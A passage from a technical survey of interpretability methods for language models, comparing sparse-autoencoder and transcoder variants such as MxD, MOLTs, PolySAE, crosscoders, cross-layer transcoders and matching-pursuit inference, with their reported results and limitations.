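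For example, let Dᵀz = (2, −1, 4), and let two experts be active, with c₁ = (1, 0.5, −1), a₁ = 1, c₂ = (0.5, 1, 0.25) and a₂ = 2. The first expert contributes (2, −0.5, −4) and the second (2, −2, 2), so the output is (4, −2.5, −2). With the shortcut, Cᵀa is (2, 2.5, −0.5), and multiplying it elementwise by (2, −1, 4) gives the same output.

If c_n contains no zeros, diag(c_n) is invertible, so W_n has the same rank as D. The trained experts came within about 1% of the maximum possible rank. Even full-rank experts are not independent of one another, because they all apply the same map and then rescale the result along the activation's coordinate axes, which may be unrelated to concepts. Each expert adds 768 parameters, while an unrestricted matrix of this size has 2.36 million free parameters.

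Oldfield and colleagues compared MxD with transcoders on four language models of up to 3 billion parameters, with matched parameter counts. On GPT-2, the transcoder had 24,576 latents and MxD had 21,490 experts, at 37.7 million parameters each. Replacing an MLP with an MxD damaged the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder, at every sparsity level they tested. MxD also beat skip transcoders, which add one linear map from input to output. With few active latents, MxD's reconstruction error was up to ten times lower than a transcoder's. The model's predictions with MxD were about equally good at every sparsity level.

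That last result is also a reason for caution. With K = 32, a transcoder describes each output with 32 numbers, while an MxD on GPT-2 also uses 3,072 hidden values that the sparsity rule doesn't apply to. The MxD could even reproduce the original MLP exactly by copying its encoder and decoder and keeping one expert with c = (1, …, 1) permanently on, in which case the sparse code would explain nothing about how the MLP works.

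Something partly like this happened in training, where one shared expert learned a common transformation and the others specialised. Training without a shared expert reduced accuracy only slightly, but two other results suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the dense part. Experts with low-rank matrices were less accurate than full-rank ones but still far better than transcoders. On Llama 3.2 3B, the error was almost ten times lower when the dense encoder had the same form as the original layer's.

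To test interpretability, the researchers looked for the single latent that best predicted a label, such as a text's topic or language. Across 24 such tasks, experts did about as well as transcoder latents. They were slightly worse on ten tasks about people's surnames. To test steering, the researchers amplified each of 100 latents and had two language models judge whether the resulting texts shared a theme and read fluently. MxD again did about as well as the alternatives. The labelling tasks use only the values a_n, so they show when an expert fires but not what its matrix does. The steering test shows that some matrices have a recognisable effect, but not how that effect depends on z.

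### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic independently developed a similar design, which they call MOLT, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They had used transcoders to study how a model adds numbers and found latents for individual sums, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. These latents form a lookup table that is accurate but misses the simpler procedure the model may be using.

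A MOLT computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_t V_t\,x$$

The vector e_t and the bias b_t determine whether transform t is active. V_t compresses the activation to r numbers, and U_t maps them back to d dimensions. Unlike MxD, a MOLT has no dense hidden layer, so everything that reaches the output passes through an active transform. A MOLT saves parameters by limiting each matrix to rank r, rather than by sharing parameters between matrices as MxD does.

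Transforms could reduce the number of weights needed for addition. Suppose the model represents final digits as ten points on a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 9 is then a rotation by 324 degrees, whatever the other digit is, so one rank-2 transform, active whenever the second number ends in 9, could handle all ten cases. Ten such transforms would cover all 100 pairs of digits, for which a lookup table needs 100 latents. A transcoder latent has 2d weights and a rank-2 transform has 5d, so the transforms need 50d weights instead of 200d.

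The transforms used in practice were much larger. Mixing transforms of different ranks worked better than giving them all the same rank, for the same number of parameters. The best mixture had two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. Together, these 31 transforms have about as many weights as 2,576 transcoder latents.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had much lower error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. Even the smallest MOLTs beat transcoders that used 1,024 times as much training compute. On a different, 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the MLP's than the transcoders' were. The architecture partly explains this, because 50 active latents limit a transcoder's Jacobian to a rank of at most 50, a limit that doesn't apply to a MOLT with 50 active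 transforms.

Comparing at equal L0 again favors the transforms, because an active transform of rank 512 can pass on 512 numbers but adds only one to L0. The training penalty grows with the size of a transform's matrix, which discourages large transforms but does not correct the count. A comparison at equal description length would be fairer.

### Interpreting a matrix

The main objection to both designs is that a richer decoder can hide structure that someone then has to interpret separately. A researcher can inspect the single vector that a transcoder latent always writes, but a matrix writes a different vector for every input.

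Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They found it about as easy to tell when a transform fires as when a transcoder latent does. One, for instance, responded to full stops and another to Spanish text. Finding out what the transforms did was harder. They trained one SAE on the activations before the layer and another on those after it, and calculated how strongly each transform connected every pair of latents:

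$$e_{target}\cdot U_t V_t\,w_{source}$$

Here w_source is the decoder vector of a latent before the layer, and e_target is the encoder vector of a latent after it. With 10,000 latents on each side, a single transform has 100 million of these connections. The strongest were hard to interpret, probably because many come from accidental overlaps between vectors.

The researchers had more success with attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another on a particular prompt. Some transforms had a clear role in these graphs, but others seemed redundant. In one case, a "France" latent influenced a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform. Many connections also ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is".

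A matrix can still be worth the extra work, because one rotation would be easier to explain than ten entries in a lookup table. But low error and a low L0 cannot show whether a transform is a simple rotation or a mix of unrelated operations. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their low-rank transforms have narrower roles than MxD's full-rank experts, but they have not compared the two.

### PolySAE: multiplying latents in the decoder

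A standard decoder adds up its latents' contributions. If the "star" and "coffee" latents are both active, it adds the same two vectors whether the text is about Starbucks or about drinking coffee under the stars. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard encoder but adds products of active latents to the decoder.

With 16,384 latents and d = 768, a separate vector for every ordered pair of latents would take 206 billion parameters. PolySAE instead projects the code onto a few shared directions and raises the results to a power:

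$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + C_1 U^\top z + \lambda_2\,C_2\,(U_{64}^\top z)^2 + \lambda_3\,C_3\,(U_{64}^\top z)^3$$

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, U₆₄ contains the first 64 of them, and the powers apply to each number separately. Squaring a projection produces products of different latents' values. If two latents have values 2 and 1, and both have weight 0.5 in a column of U, their projection onto that column is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. Separately, they would give 1 and 0.25, so the additional 1.0 comes from their product and appears only when both are active.

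For GPT-2, this adds about 688,000 parameters, or 2.7% of the number in a standard SAE. Only about 98,000 of them are for the products, and the rest come from splitting the linear decoder into two matrices.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on four language models. PolySAE's squared error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero turns PolySAE into a standard SAE, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than a standard SAE's. The products evidently did little to improve reconstruction.

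The gains came in tests of how well latents predict labels such as a text's language or a person's profession. With one latent per label, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 8.3 points across the twelve comparisons. With five latents per label, the gain was 5.5 points. The TopK results show how much it varied:

| Model | SAE, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | SAE, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
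|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

On Gemma, the largest of the four models, the standard SAE was seven points ahead of PolySAE once the test allowed five latents. PolySAE seems to do more to concentrate information in fewer latents than to add information.

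It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the products, because all three versions of the decoder compared in the main ablation include them. Some of the gain comes from making the columns of U perpendicular, which raised the F1 score from 75.0 to 77.9 without adding parameters.

To test whether the products are interpretable, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 pairs of latents that interact. About 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching a concept that combines the two, as "star" and "coffee" do in Starbucks. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside the score for randomly paired latents, since a language model can often invent a connection. The other 88% of pairs also affect the reconstruction. With 64 latents active, each token has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so a complete explanation could need many more terms than the 64 latents that L0 counts.

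They also found almost no correlation (0.06) between how strongly two latents interact and how often they fire together. They took this as evidence that the products capture meaning rather than word frequency, but random weights would probably show a low correlation too.

The steering test added the ordinary decoder vectors of two latents to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a target word became more likely. For example, adding "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's vectors worked better than a standard SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. But the test never used the products, and the concepts came from the researchers' examples of successful PolySAE interactions. The test shows that PolySAE learned useful linear directions for those concepts.

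### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, build the multiplication into the latents. Each latent is the product of two projections:

$$f_j = (l_j\cdot x)(r_j\cdot x)$$

The decoder reconstructs X, the list of all d² products of two coordinates of x, instead of x itself. If row j of the matrix B contains all the products of an entry of l_j and an entry of r_j, then

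$$f = BX, \qquad \hat{X} = B^\top f$$

Because the autoencoder uses tied weights, each latent needs only the two vectors l_j and r_j. The autoencoder therefore has the same number of weights as an untied SAE of equal width.

For Qwen3 0.6B, where d = 1,024, X has more than a million entries. Training avoids calculating them all by expanding the squared error:

$$\lVert \hat{X}-X\rVert^2 = f^\top (BB^\top) f - 2f^\top f + \lVert x\rVert^4, \qquad (BB^\top)_{ij} = (l_i\cdot l_j)(r_i\cdot r_j)$$

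Every term now depends only on inner products between vectors of length d.

Quadratic latents suit curved concepts. If one latent computes x₁² and another computes x₂², their sum is constant around a circle, whereas a ReLU latent tends to cover only an arc. Any weighted sum of quadratic latents is also quadratic, so a researcher can calculate from the weights alone which subspace the sum depends on most.

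Dooms and Gauderis used this to search for manifolds. They added a bottleneck that mixes latents, combined groups of ten strongly interacting latents, and plotted activations in the three most important dimensions of each group. One plot shows the first digits of years on a circle. They inspected about 50 groups and published the most interesting ones. Roughly half showed some nonlinear structure, while most concepts looked linear.

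Unlike a standard SAE, this method gives x and −x the same code, because their products are identical. The reconstruction X̂ also usually isn't the set of products of any single vector, so it doesn't directly provide an x̂ to put back into the language model. Computing the usual cross-entropy score therefore requires an extra step that recovers an activation. Dooms and Gauderis leave steering and other causal tests to future work, so the plots show shapes in the activations but not whether the model uses them.

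Their latents are also never forced to exactly zero, so L0 does not apply. The overall reconstructions of two models trained from different seeds were more than 99% similar, but this does not show that their individual latents match.

### Hierarchical SAEs

In a hierarchical SAE, an active latent opens a small dictionary of its own. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, based the design on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a general "dog" vector and a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A Matryoshka SAE encourages a hierarchy through its training loss, whereas this design builds one into the architecture:

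$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\in \mathrm{top}\,k}\Big(z_j\,w_j + P_j^{up}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j\big(P_j^{down}x\big)\Big)$$

Each of the k active latents contributes its decoder vector w_j as usual. For each of these latents, the matrix P_j^down also projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where a small SAE activates one of 16 or 64 sub-latents. P_j^up then maps the result back to the original space. If a latent for "dog" is inactive, none of its sub-latents can fire.

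On Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, a standard latent has 4,608 weights. Adding 16 sub-latents in a four-dimensional space brings the total to 23,168, so 17 decoder vectors use about as many weights as five standard latents. The sub-latents need few weights because they are confined to a small space. Running them also takes little compute, because only k of the small SAEs operate on each token.

With 64 sub-latents per latent, a hierarchical SAE matched the reconstruction quality of a standard SAE that needed four times as much compute. Both had 32 active latents, but each one in the hierarchical SAE also activated a sub-latent, for a total of 64 active coordinates. The hierarchical SAE also had five to nine times as many parameters as a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents. A comparison with a standard SAE at an L0 of 64 would separate the benefit of the hierarchy from that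 of more active coordinates.

Muchane and colleagues acknowledge that many changes can improve reconstruction but reduce interpretability, so they ran two further tests. On the first-letter test, the hierarchical SAE had less absorption than a standard one, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. For English and French, an average of 8.4 of the hierarchical SAE's latents appeared in only one of the two sets, versus 9.8 for the standard SAE. The improvement was similar for the other language pairs.

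Both results concern the general latents, and the hierarchy may not be the only cause. The training loss also rewarded the top level for reconstructing activations without its sub-latents, and it penalized overlap between different latents' encoder and decoder vectors. The evidence that sub-latents are specific versions of their parents consists of examples, such as a "marriage" latent with sub-latents for divorce and engagement. These examples are convincing, but they don't show how often a parent and its sub-latents are sensibly related.

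The rule that only one sub-latent per parent can fire suits mutually exclusive categories, such as dog breeds, better than overlapping ones, such as royal weddings and recent weddings. *Digging Deeper* (2026) lets several sub-latents of the same parent fire together, which makes the code more flexible but longer.

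## Decoders shared across layers

A concept often persists through many layers of a network, so dictionaries trained on each layer separately may relearn it. A multi-layer SAE avoids this by using the same encoder and decoder at every layer, which works best if a concept keeps its direction. A crosscoder instead gives each latent a separate decoder vector for every layer, so one latent can follow a concept whose direction changes. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one.

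### Counting the matrices

The table shows what each design costs for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and d = 768, with dictionaries of 24,576 latents.

| Design | Total latents | Encoder matrices | Decoder matrices | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | 24,576 | 1 | 1 | 38 million |
| 12 separate SAEs or transcoders | 294,912 | 12 | 12 | 453 million |
| Crosscoder | 24,576 | 12 | 12 | 453 million |
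| Cross-layer transcoder | 294,912 | 12 | 78 | 1,699 million |

A crosscoder has as many weights as 12 separate SAEs but only a twelfth as many latents. In the cross-layer transcoder, latents in the first layer write to 12 layers, those in the second write to 11, and so on, for a total of 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 decoder matrices. With L layers, the total is L(L + 1)/2, so it grows with the square of the depth.

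One of the open cross-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied has 16,384 latents at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Its 351 decoder matrices have 13.2 billion weights in total, several times as many as the language model has. For the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 latents per layer, the decoder needs 666 matrices and about 89 billion weights.

### One decoder for every layer

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) trained a single TopK SAE on the residual stream of all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. The paper compared this SAE with SAEs trained on one layer each, using the six-layer Pythia-70M. Every SAE had 32,768 latents and used 32 of them to reconstruct each activation. The loss columns show how much each SAE's reconstructions raised the model's cross-entropy.

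| Layer | Unexplained variance, single-layer | Unexplained variance, multi-layer | Loss increase, single-layer | Loss increase, multi-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 11.2% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 12.1% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 9.1% | 10.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 13.6% | 13.7% | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Compared with six separate SAEs, the multi-layer SAE left about a tenth more variance unexplained on average and raised the loss slightly more, but it used a sixth of the weights. The table omits the last layer, whose activations mainly encode the next-token prediction.

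This is a good result because the layers differ. The SAE trained on the first layer left 38% of the second layer's variance unexplained, and 68% of the fifth layer's. The shared dictionary must have learned directions that suit different layers, and its 64 times as many latents as dimensions gave it enough room to do so. A narrower dictionary might do worse. On Gemma 2 2B, the multi-layer SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 1.48. It is unclear how much of this large error comes from sharing, because Lawson and colleagues trained single-layer SAEs only on the three smallest Pythia models.

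Sharing saves storage but not training computation, since the SAE still has to process every layer's activations.

### Latents rarely stay on from layer to layer

Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay active in later layers. To test this, they treated a latent's values on one token as a distribution over layers. If a latent has the value 3 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 4, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the variance of the layer number is 0.75. A latent that fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 4 on another has zero variance on each token but nonzero variance across the two.

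Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single latent was active averaged 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, depending on the language model, so individual latents were active at a wide range of layers. But the variance within a single token was only about 1–10% of a latent's total, so most of the variance came from the latent firing at different layers on different tokens.

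This is surprising because neighbouring layers have fairly similar activations. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of decoder vectors similar enough to be copies, which is evidence against the explanation that the SAE learned several copies of each latent, one for each range of layers. They also converted each layer's activations to the final layer's coordinates with a tuned lens, a linear map trained in advance for each layer. Latents were then active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained. The TopK rule may contribute, since a latent can become inactive when 32 others become larger, even if its concept is still present.

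A shared decoder therefore saves many weights, but it doesn't provide latents that track a concept through the model as it processes a token.

### Crosscoders and the layers they read

A crosscoder has one code for all the layers it covers. It adds up what the layers' encoders detect, applies the sparsity rule once, and decodes the result separately for each layer:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell\,z + b_\ell$$

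In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models, with 16,384 latents and an average of 64 active. To measure how many layers each latent really uses, they set each layer's input to zero in turn and recorded the relative change in the latent's value. Functional coherence is the sum of these changes divided by the largest, so its maximum is 8. If removing one layer changes a latent by 80%, removing another changes it by 40%, and removing any of the other six has no effect, the coherence is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5.

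On Pythia-410M, the ratio averaged about 2, but it was above 7 when calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors. So a typical latent wrote to all eight layers, but its value depended mainly on one or two of them.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn concepts that span layers, but it may not be one. The residual stream carries information forward, so one layer may be enough to detect a concept that is present in all eight. Latents in a cross-layer transcoder also read from one layer and write to many by design.

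### Factorising the weights

In a standard crosscoder, nothing links a latent's decoder vectors at different layers. Factorised masked crosscoders, or fmxcoders, stack the decoder matrices into a three-dimensional array whose axes are activation coordinates, latents and layers. They build this array from shared parts, and do the same for the encoder.

The simpler of two versions uses R shared patterns. Each pattern r combines a direction w_r with a profile v_r that gives its strength at each layer, and latent i stores one coefficient u_ir per pattern:

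$$D_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_{jr}\,u_{ir}\,v_{\ell r}$$

Suppose one pattern has direction (1, 0) and strengths 1, 1, 1 at three layers, and another has direction (0, 1) and strengths 0, 1, 2. A latent with coefficients 2 and 1 has the decoder vectors (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2), whose direction changes gradually across the layers. The latent stores only its two coefficients instead of the six entries of these vectors.

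The main version, a tensor ring, gives each latent a small matrix instead of a list of coefficients:

$$D_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell\big)$$

Here A_j belongs to activation coordinate j, B_i to latent i and C_ℓ to layer ℓ. A layer's matrix can therefore affect different latents differently.

In the main experiments, Demou and colleagues chose sizes that matched the number of weights in a standard crosscoder. For GPT-2, B_i is a 244 × 25 matrix, so each latent has 6,100 decoder weights of its own, compared with 768 × 8 = 6,144 in a standard crosscoder. At this size the factorisation restricts each latent very little. It mainly changes training, because an update to a shared part alters every latent at every layer.

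### What the layer mask does

The second change is to hide layers at random during training. For each token, each layer's activation has an independent probability p of being replaced with zeros in the encoder's input. The decoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. If a latent reads only layer 3, hiding that layer removes the latent's contribution from all eight reconstructions, whereas a latent that reads several layers loses only part of its value. With p = 0.05, at least one layer is hidden on about a third of tokens.

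Combining factorisation with masking roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither factorisation alone nor masking a standard crosscoder increased it. The measure favours masked models, however, because it zeroes layers the same way their training did.

The table gives results for the smallest and largest of the four language models. F1 is the average score for predicting a label from a single latent, as in the PolySAE tests.

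| Design | GPT-2 squared error | GPT-2 F1 | Gemma 2 2B squared error | Gemma 2 2B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAE | 0.53 | 65.7 | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 0.64 | 67.6 | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| Factorised, no mask | 0.32 | 78.3 | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Factorised, p = 0.05 | 0.33 | 73.5 | 2.07 | 73.0 |

The SAE has an advantage in reconstruction because it uses its 64 active latents on one layer, while a crosscoder has to cover eight. The factorised crosscoders still had lower error than the SAE on GPT-2, but their error was higher on Gemma.

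The large gap between the two kinds of crosscoder must come from training, because a standard crosscoder could copy a factorised one exactly. A better training recipe might therefore close much of the gap. Demou and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Masking lowered F1 by five to nine points on all four language models, so latents that depend on more layers were not better at detecting these labels. Demou and colleagues point instead to what the latents respond to. In their Gemma examples, latents with high coherence fired on US states or on words for supernatural beings, while those with low coherence fired on digits or closing brackets. GPT-4o-mini judged 3,319 of the masked model's latents to be semantic, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. This comparison did not include the unmasked factorised model, so the mask may have contributed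 little to the increase.

Using fewer weights restricts the latents. On Pythia-410M, cutting the weights to an eighth raised the squared error of the tensor-ring version from about 0.032 to 0.083. The simpler version's error rose only to about 0.045, no worse than the 0.05 of the full-size standard crosscoder. At that size, the simpler version has about as many weights as a multi-layer SAE of the same width, but its latents can still change direction between layers. F1 also fell with fewer weights.

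### What a cross-layer transcoder gains from its larger decoder

A cross-layer transcoder predicts the output of each MLP layer by adding contributions from latents in that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to make it easier to trace how a model computes an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew graphs of how latents influence one another on a given prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in the first layer that wrote directly to the later layers.

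One comparison used an 18-layer model and gave the cross-layer transcoder and the separate per-layer transcoders 10 million latents each. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. On another, the replacement score, which is the share of influence that reaches the output entirely through latents and not through reconstruction errors, was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with the separate ones.

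With equal numbers of latents, the cross-layer transcoder had nine times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders, because each latent has a decoder for its own layer and every later one, an average of nine across the model's 17 MLP layers. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared the designs at equal training compute, the cross-layer transcoder did better on some measures and about as well on others. The larger decoder therefore seems worthwhile for tracing, since the design needs fewer latents to reach a given quality.

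Shorter paths can also be misleading. Suppose a latent in layer 1 detects Copenhagen and activates a latent in layer 2 that writes "Denmark". If the second fires whenever the first does, a cross-layer transcoder can let the first write "Denmark" into layer 2's output and drop the second. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser, but the graph leaves out a step that the model performs. Separate transcoders can't skip this step, because only latents in layer 2 can write to layer 2's output.

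*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder replaced circuits of several steps with sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties favored this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar case in their Copenhagen example, where the cross-layer graph hid an interaction that separate transcoders showed: the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced one another.

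Writing to later layers also changes where latents are most useful. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B with 360 active latents per token. Instead of allowing ten per layer, they kept the 360 latents with the largest total output across all layers. After training, about 14 latents were active in each middle layer and fewer than one in the last layer, whose output came largely from latents in earlier layers. Unexplained variance fell only from 27.6% to 27.1% overall, although reconstruction got worse in the last nine layers. The replacement score rose from 0.58 to 0.62 on 100 prompts.

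### Reducing the cross-layer decoder

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), who present the open-source training library *CLT-Forge*, write that cross-layer transcoders still need a lot of computing resources, partly because of the number of parameters and the memory they take up. Ameisen and colleagues suggest replacing the separate decoder vectors with linear maps from layer to layer, which all latents would share. In the GPT-2 example, this would take 12 decoder matrices and 66 maps of 768 × 768 numbers, or 265 million weights instead of 1,472 million.

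They didn't test the idea, which assumes that all concepts change direction between layers according to the same rule. The tuned-lens version of the multi-layer SAE makes a similar assumption. It disturbed the predictions of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M less than the ordinary multi-layer SAE did, but it disturbed those of Pythia-410M more.

Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders limit the connections between latents without shrinking the decoder. An earlier latent's direct effect on a later one depends on the inner product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. A learned mask sets most of these connections to zero, so each latent depends on a limited set of earlier ones. The same connections apply to every input, which should make the circuits easier to study.

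The mask must be stored in addition to all the decoder vectors. With 24,576 latents per layer, the mask between two layers has 604 million entries, and the masks for all 66 pairs of layers in GPT-2 would have about 40 billion. Storing only 1,000 candidate connections per latent would greatly reduce this number, but so far this is only a proposal.

In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved with more connections, and many connections looked sensible. But the error stayed high even without a mask, because each layer's latents received the imperfect reconstructions of earlier layers. Many latents also died. In the version examined most closely, a typical live latent still had about 100 connections, too many to read easily.

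### Block crosscoders

Crosscoders can also compare two models instead of several layers. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a two-model crosscoder that uses blocks. Its encoder adds the contributions of models A and B, then selects blocks by norm, and each model has its own decoder vectors for every block.

The synthetic test data had 64 concepts shared by models A and B, 32 found only in A and 32 found only in B. The crosscoder often put a concept from A and an unrelated one from B into the same block. In a block of three coordinates, for example, a circle from A could use the first two and a line segment from B the third. A's decoder ignores the third coordinate and B's ignores the first two, so both reconstructions can be exact.

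An ordinary crosscoder latent has only one activation value, which both decoders use. It could combine the two concepts without error only if they always appeared together in fixed proportion. A block can represent them even when they vary independently.

Jerpelea and Ananthram took the remedy from earlier work on crosscoders. It reserves some blocks for each model and shares the rest. Each model's decoder vectors are fixed at zero in the blocks reserved for the other. Mixed blocks became much rarer in the synthetic test, but they can still occur in the shared blocks, where neither decoder is fixed at zero.

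They then trained the reserved design on paired activations from the vision models DINO and CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 for each model. Leaving out the zero vectors would cut the decoder weights by a quarter. The crosscoder explained 71% of the variance for DINO and 66% for CLIP, with only one dead block.

To see what the crosscoder had learned, they trained a block-based model on each network separately and looked for crosscoder blocks that fired on the same inputs as blocks in those models.

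| | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a match in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Matches in shared blocks | 26% | 62% |
| Matches in DINO's blocks | 73% | 5% |
| Matches in CLIP's blocks | 1% | 33% |

The crosscoder reproduced most of DINO's dictionary, largely in the blocks reserved for DINO, but only about half of CLIP's. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual concepts are mostly a subset of DINO's or are harder to recover. The sizes of the three groups may also have affected the result, because the researchers had to choose them before knowing how many concepts the models share.

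## Matching pursuit and other iterative inference

The designs described so far change the decoder, but reconstruction can be poor even when the decoder contains the right vectors, because the encoder may select the wrong ones or give them the wrong coefficients. In that case, a better way of computing the code would lower the error without adding decoder weights.

### The amortisation gap

For a given decoder and L0, each activation has a best possible code. The amortisation gap is the difference between that code and the one the encoder computes in a single pass. As Mencattini and colleagues note, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to return the best code for every activation and training finds weights that make it do so.

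*From Flat to Hierarchical*, following Hindupur and colleagues, describes the sparsity rule in a standard encoder as a projection. The encoder matrix first produces a raw value for each latent. ReLU then replaces these values with the nearest code that has no negative entries, while TopK replaces them with the nearest code that has at most k non-zero entries. The encoder doesn't search for the code that best reconstructs the activation, and the nearest code may not be that one, because each raw value is calculated without regard to which other latents will be active.

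O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a linear encoder followed by ReLU always has an amortisation gap when there are more concepts than dimensions. They assume that any two concepts can occur together and that a better method could recover every code.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the encoder recovers every code exactly. When concept A is present alone, the raw value of its latent must equal A's strength, and the same goes for concept B. When both are present, each latent's raw value is the sum of what A and B each contribute. Latent A's raw value must still equal A's strength, so B must contribute zero to it. This applies to every pair, so N concepts need N raw values that vary independently. This is impossible because the encoder calculates all of them from an activation with fewer than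 N numbers.

The theorem shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. Its standard is exact recovery of every possible code, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that one-pass encoders can recover most codes under some random models. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives rough estimates of how much inference might matter. With a million concepts and 100 present at a time, the best nonlinear methods would need about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a purely linear readout would need about 20,000. Many language models have activations with a few thousand dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear methods but not for the linear one. However, both estimates leave out constant factors, and an SAE's encoder is not purely linear.

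### Comparing encoders

O'Neill and colleagues compared methods for inferring sparse codes on synthetic activations with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, with three concepts present at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between the true and inferred codes. When every method had the correct decoder, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and optimising each code separately scored highest.

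When the methods also had to learn the decoder, optimising the codes of a trained SAE gave about the same score as using the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which solves for the codes throughout training, scored over 10% higher than the other methods and learned more accurate decoder vectors than the SAE. This may be partly because the true strengths followed a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU latent can't represent negative values.

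They also trained three models on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents, using 406 million tokens. The iterative method took 100 gradient steps to compute the codes for each batch. The interpretability score is an F1 score for predicting where a latent fires.

| Encoder | Normalised error | L0 | Dead latents | Median interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
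| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer did better on error, sparsity and interpretability. O'Neill and colleagues see this as evidence against a concern raised by Bricken and colleagues, who kept their encoder simple because a more powerful one might find features that the language model doesn't use. But an interpretability score measures only how easy a latent is to describe, not whether the language model uses it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the quality of the codes, because the larger encoder had about 149 million weights, compared with 13 million for the standard one, and each encoder had its own decoder.

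The iterative method's higher error is hard to interpret because its L0 was about half that of the other methods. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised it for experiments of this size.

### How matching pursuit works

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, chooses latents one at a time. It starts with a residual r equal to the activation. At each step, it finds the decoder vector with the largest projection, uses that projection as the latent's value, and subtracts the contribution from the residual. If the decoder vectors have unit length, then

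$$j_t = \arg\max_j\; w_j\cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{j_t}\cdot r_t)\,w_{j_t}$$

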